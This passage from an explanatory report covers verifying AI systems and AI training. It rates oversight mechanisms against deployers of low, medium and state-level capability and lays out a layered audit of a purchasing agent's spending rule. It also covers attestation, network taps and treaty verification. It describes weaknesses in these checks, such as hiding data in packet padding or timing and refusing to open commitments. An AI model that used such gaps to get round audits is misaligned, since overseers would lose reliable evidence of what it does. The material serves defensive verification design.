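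Ansari therefore rated each mechanism again against twelve kinds of adversary, including deployers of low, medium and state-level capability. These are the ratings closest to the purchasing agent's three claims, with the count for all twenty mechanisms in the last row:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Low-capability deployer | Medium-capability deployer | State-level deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on an agent's actions | Deployable | Adequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
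| Signed tool calls | Deployable | Adequate | Adequate | Partial |
| Rate limits | Deployable | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| TEE attestation of a model's answers | Near-term | Partial | Adequate | Partial |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers | Needs research | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Number rated adequate, out of 20 | | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The main reason for the zero is that a state can run models on its own servers. Most of the methods on the list are meters, filters and limits that platforms operate, and these don't apply there. Signatures and attestations hold up better because a state would have to attack the keys to forge them, though it might manage to do so.

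Some ratings are doubtful. TEE attestation is rated only partly effective against a weak deployer but adequate against a stronger one, even though a stronger deployer can do everything a weaker one can. The rating for signed tool calls looks too high, since a developer's software can leave a call out of the record before anyone signs it. The low rating for zero-knowledge proofs concerns proofs of what a large model computed, which Ansari considers orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use. FlashProve and similar systems have since reduced that cost, and the rating doesn't apply to a proof about a spending limit, which takes milliseconds.

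To check reliability, Ansari also had an engineer with no previous involvement re-rate the readiness of seven of the twenty mechanisms. The engineer agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements most, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. The unweighted kappa was 0.53. Changing a single rating would move the weighted kappa by about 0.13. Nobody re-rated the judgments about adversaries, so the finding about states rests on one person's coding, though the reasoning behind it is clear and hard to dispute.

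### A layered scheme for the three claims

If the purchasing agent's developer might be determined to deceive but has no government backing, an auditor could check the three claims in five steps. Each step leaves an assumption that a later step addresses or that the parties must accept.

1. Commitment. At every configuration change, the developer commits to the new version, including the hashes of OrderWatch and each tool, and publishes the result. It can't rewrite the history afterwards. The auditor still has to assume that the committed file is the one in use.
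2. Proof of the rule. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed file requires approval at $500 or below, lists only the four tools, and sends every action to OrderWatch. The remaining assumption is that the circuit means the same as the claims, including the rule about same-day totals.
3. Attestation. A wrapper in a TEE reports that it has loaded the committed file, and signs payments with a key that exists only there. This ties the file to a running server, provided that the chip is sound, nobody has tampered with the machine, and the agent has no other way to pay or act.
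4. Sampled records. The auditor matches the bank's full list against the log, draws entries at random for closer inspection, and slips in test invoices. This assumes that the bank's list is complete and that the auditor knows about every account.
5. Human review of the residue. A person examines whatever the first four steps could not settle. The parties have to trust that person's competence, independence and discretion.

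The proof and the attestation must refer to the same commitment. Otherwise the developer could prove that file A obeys the rule and attest that the server loaded file B. Both statements would be true, but they wouldn't show that the file the server loaded obeys the rule. Each log entry should also include the commitment in force at the time, so the auditor knows which version of the rules applied to a payment.

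In the hypothetical March audit, automatic matching would leave nine items for the reviewer: seven that appear in only one of the two records and two daily totals without a valid approval. The reviewer would see the details of those nine items but not of the several hundred ordinary purchases. They would also handle questions that require judgment, such as whether a finance manager who approves 40 orders in two minutes is actually reviewing them.

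Most customers don't need all five steps. The commitment and the bank comparison provide most of the protection against a careless or tempted developer. The proof is worth adding when several customers want the same assurance and the developer doesn't want to tell any of them the exact threshold. The attestation matters most for claims 2 and 3, because a bank statement can't show which tools the agent called or whether an order reached OrderWatch.

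### Ways to avoid relying on one party

The attestation step depends on a single chip maker unless the developer uses two. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, a system in which Intel and AMD TEEs verify each other without a shared authority. Joining the outputs of two hash functions, as in the warhead passports, similarly divides trust between the two functions.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes another option, replicated execution, in which several providers run the same computation and a referee settles any disagreement. One honest provider is enough to expose a false result. However, outsiders can't check the result on their own, and every provider that repeats the purchasing agent's work would normally have to see its prompt.

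The parties can also share control of changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari's companion survey, covers proposals in which a large training run starts only after every required party has signed it cryptographically. Similarly, the wrapper could accept a new configuration only if both the developer and the customer have signed it. The customer could sign a hash without seeing the prompt, but would then know only that a change had occurred.

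Jointly built equipment usually includes one component that both sides have to trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for AI data centres that avoids this. A device on the data centre's connection to the outside world hashes everything that enters or leaves, and only the hashes go to the auditor, along an optical fibre. A passive splitter, which divides the light and contains no processor, gives the operator a copy of the same signal. The operator can then confirm that the signal contains only correct hashes, but can't alter what the auditor receives.

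Hashing alone would miss messages hidden in the form of the traffic. An operator could encode data in the padding of network packets, in arbitrary port numbers or in the exact moment each packet leaves. The device therefore rewrites the fields that the operator could set freely and changes the packets' timing. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random, and the operator has to give the matching data to a separate facility, which checks it without showing it to the auditor. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random picks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The device would catch results leaving the building, but not a secret computation whose results stay inside. It also requires physical monitoring to ensure that nobody runs a second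 cable.

If the developer and the auditor don't trust each other's random numbers, they can generate one together. Suppose the log has 407 payments, numbered 0 to 406. The developer commits to a secret number, say 251, and the auditor then announces 330. The developer opens its commitment, and they add the two numbers to get 581. Since that is above 406, they subtract 407 and audit payment 174. Either side can make the result unpredictable by choosing its own number at random. However, the developer learns the result first and may refuse to open the commitment if it dislikes payment 174, so a refusal must count as a failed audit.

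### When another layer adds a weakness

Suppose two checks each have a 5% chance of missing a cheat, a 5% chance of leaking a secret and a 2% chance of failing an honest developer. If the developer must pass both and their failures are independent, a cheat gets through only 0.25% of the time. But the chance of a leak rises to 9.75%, because either check can cause one, and an honest developer fails about 4% of the time. With five such checks, an honest developer would fail nearly 10% of the time, and auditors who see that many false alarms will start to ignore them.

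Combining checks also helps less against cheats when the checks tend to fail together. A developer with a private server room can attack the memory of both an Intel machine and an AMD machine there, so two reports from that room are not much better than one. Moving one of the machines to a neutral data centre would probably help more than adding a third brand of chip.

Some layers, such as a published guardrail, create new things to steal or abuse. The network device designed by Cankaya and colleagues requires the operator to keep a full copy of its traffic for as long as the agreement lasts, and that copy is an attractive target for thieves.

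A layer can also stop the system from working. Allen and colleagues distinguish three properties of a trusted computer, integrity, confidentiality and availability, and note that different designs provide different ones. Blockchains, for example, provide strong availability but don't keep data confidential by default, so a developer should publish only commitments on them. If the bank requires a fresh attestation for every payment, an outage at the attestation service stops the customer's purchases. Somebody will then ask for an emergency bypass, which a determined cheat will use.

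### A regulator at home and a treaty between rivals

A domestic regulator can compel testimony, seize servers and punish lies, so it doesn't need methods that defeat every trick. It can also require the bank to keep records and forbid the developer from instructing the bank. Ansari's mapping lists seven mechanisms as main tools for a domestic regulator. Five of them restrict use directly, including licences, rate limits and shut-off powers. The mapping lists attestation and signed tool calls as supporting tools.

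For a treaty, Ansari reverses the emphasis. Attestation, signed tool calls and reports of capability tests become main tools, because states can set up a shared authority to recognise one another's evidence. Limits on an individual agent's actions, such as the $500 rule, become irrelevant because managing such settings through a treaty is impractical. Treaty partners depend most on verification, yet even its strongest forms get only a "partial" rating against a state.

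The outside records are weaker too, because the inspected state controls its banks and cloud companies. Daley adds that a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what it reveals, but people must still decide how much remaining risk a government should accept and who judges ambiguous evidence. If inspectors discover a prohibited training run only after the developer has copied the finished model, they are too late to prevent it. Daley therefore wants evidence during training, a quick procedure for challenges, and agreed responses that start with closer inspection and can escalate to suspending market access.

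*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests two alternatives for rivals who don't trust the monitoring of their chips. They might give each other full visibility of what the chips are running, but that would give up the secrecy that the methods in the table were meant to protect. Or they might switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they are off, losing the income from running AI models.

Daley favours joint tests before negotiating positions become fixed. The scientists who developed monitoring for the nuclear test ban spent two decades on such work, which he considers far too long for AI.

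### Waiting for new chips or starting with existing ones

Researchers disagree about what hardware this evidence should rest on. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues against relying on proprietary chips to verify AI training. Only a few companies make them, and rival states can't base an agreement on one company's supply chain. Designing, certifying and installing special verification chips would also take six to ten years.

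An alternative from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues doesn't rely on accurate reports from the training chips. The developer commits to its data, starting model and procedure. During training, a network tap hashes the messages between machines while the developer commits to intermediate results. The auditor then picks a step at random, and the developer must prove in zero knowledge that the agreed procedure produced both the committed results and the observed messages. The researchers estimate that a proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months and would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training.

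That estimate depends on solving thirteen open problems. Nobody has built an open-hardware tap fast enough for the job. Nor has anyone demonstrated the hardest step, proving the calculations that adjust a model during training, for a model with even a million parameters. If that step fails, the scheme would have to be redesigned. A weaker version for early users replaces the auditor's tap with a network card that attests to its own software. These critics of proprietary hardware would therefore accept some of it at the start, but not as the final arrangement against a well-resourced cheat.

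The case for starting with existing hardware is that much of it already works. Ansari argues that product decisions are holding back attestation of AI models, since cloud companies already sell the necessary machines. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that an auditor can rerun a model on current software and get a bit-for-bit identical result. The auditor needs to know the hardware, the software versions, the model's weights, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests the server processed together. Auditors can therefore do spot checks without new chips, though the auditor's machine has to hold the model.

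Sensors and taps outside the chip are a middle option. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, find that engineers can add them to existing chips and avoid the worst hardware security problems. However, the measurements are less precise, and the most thorough taps would require redesigning the equipment around the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more cautious about existing hardware, warning that a system allowing chips to run only approved work could be very difficult to make robust without new devices.

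The two camps mostly have different cheats in mind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* supports both, rating attestation as near-term if it builds on commercial products but in need of research before it can withstand a state with physical access to the machines. For a treaty, the objection to proprietary chips is strong, and starting with today's hardware makes sense mainly as practice. For the purchasing agent, waiting for a better chip would be a mistake, because the commitment, the proof of the rule and the comparison with the bank don't depend on any special chip. If a better one arrives, the developer has to replace only the attestation.
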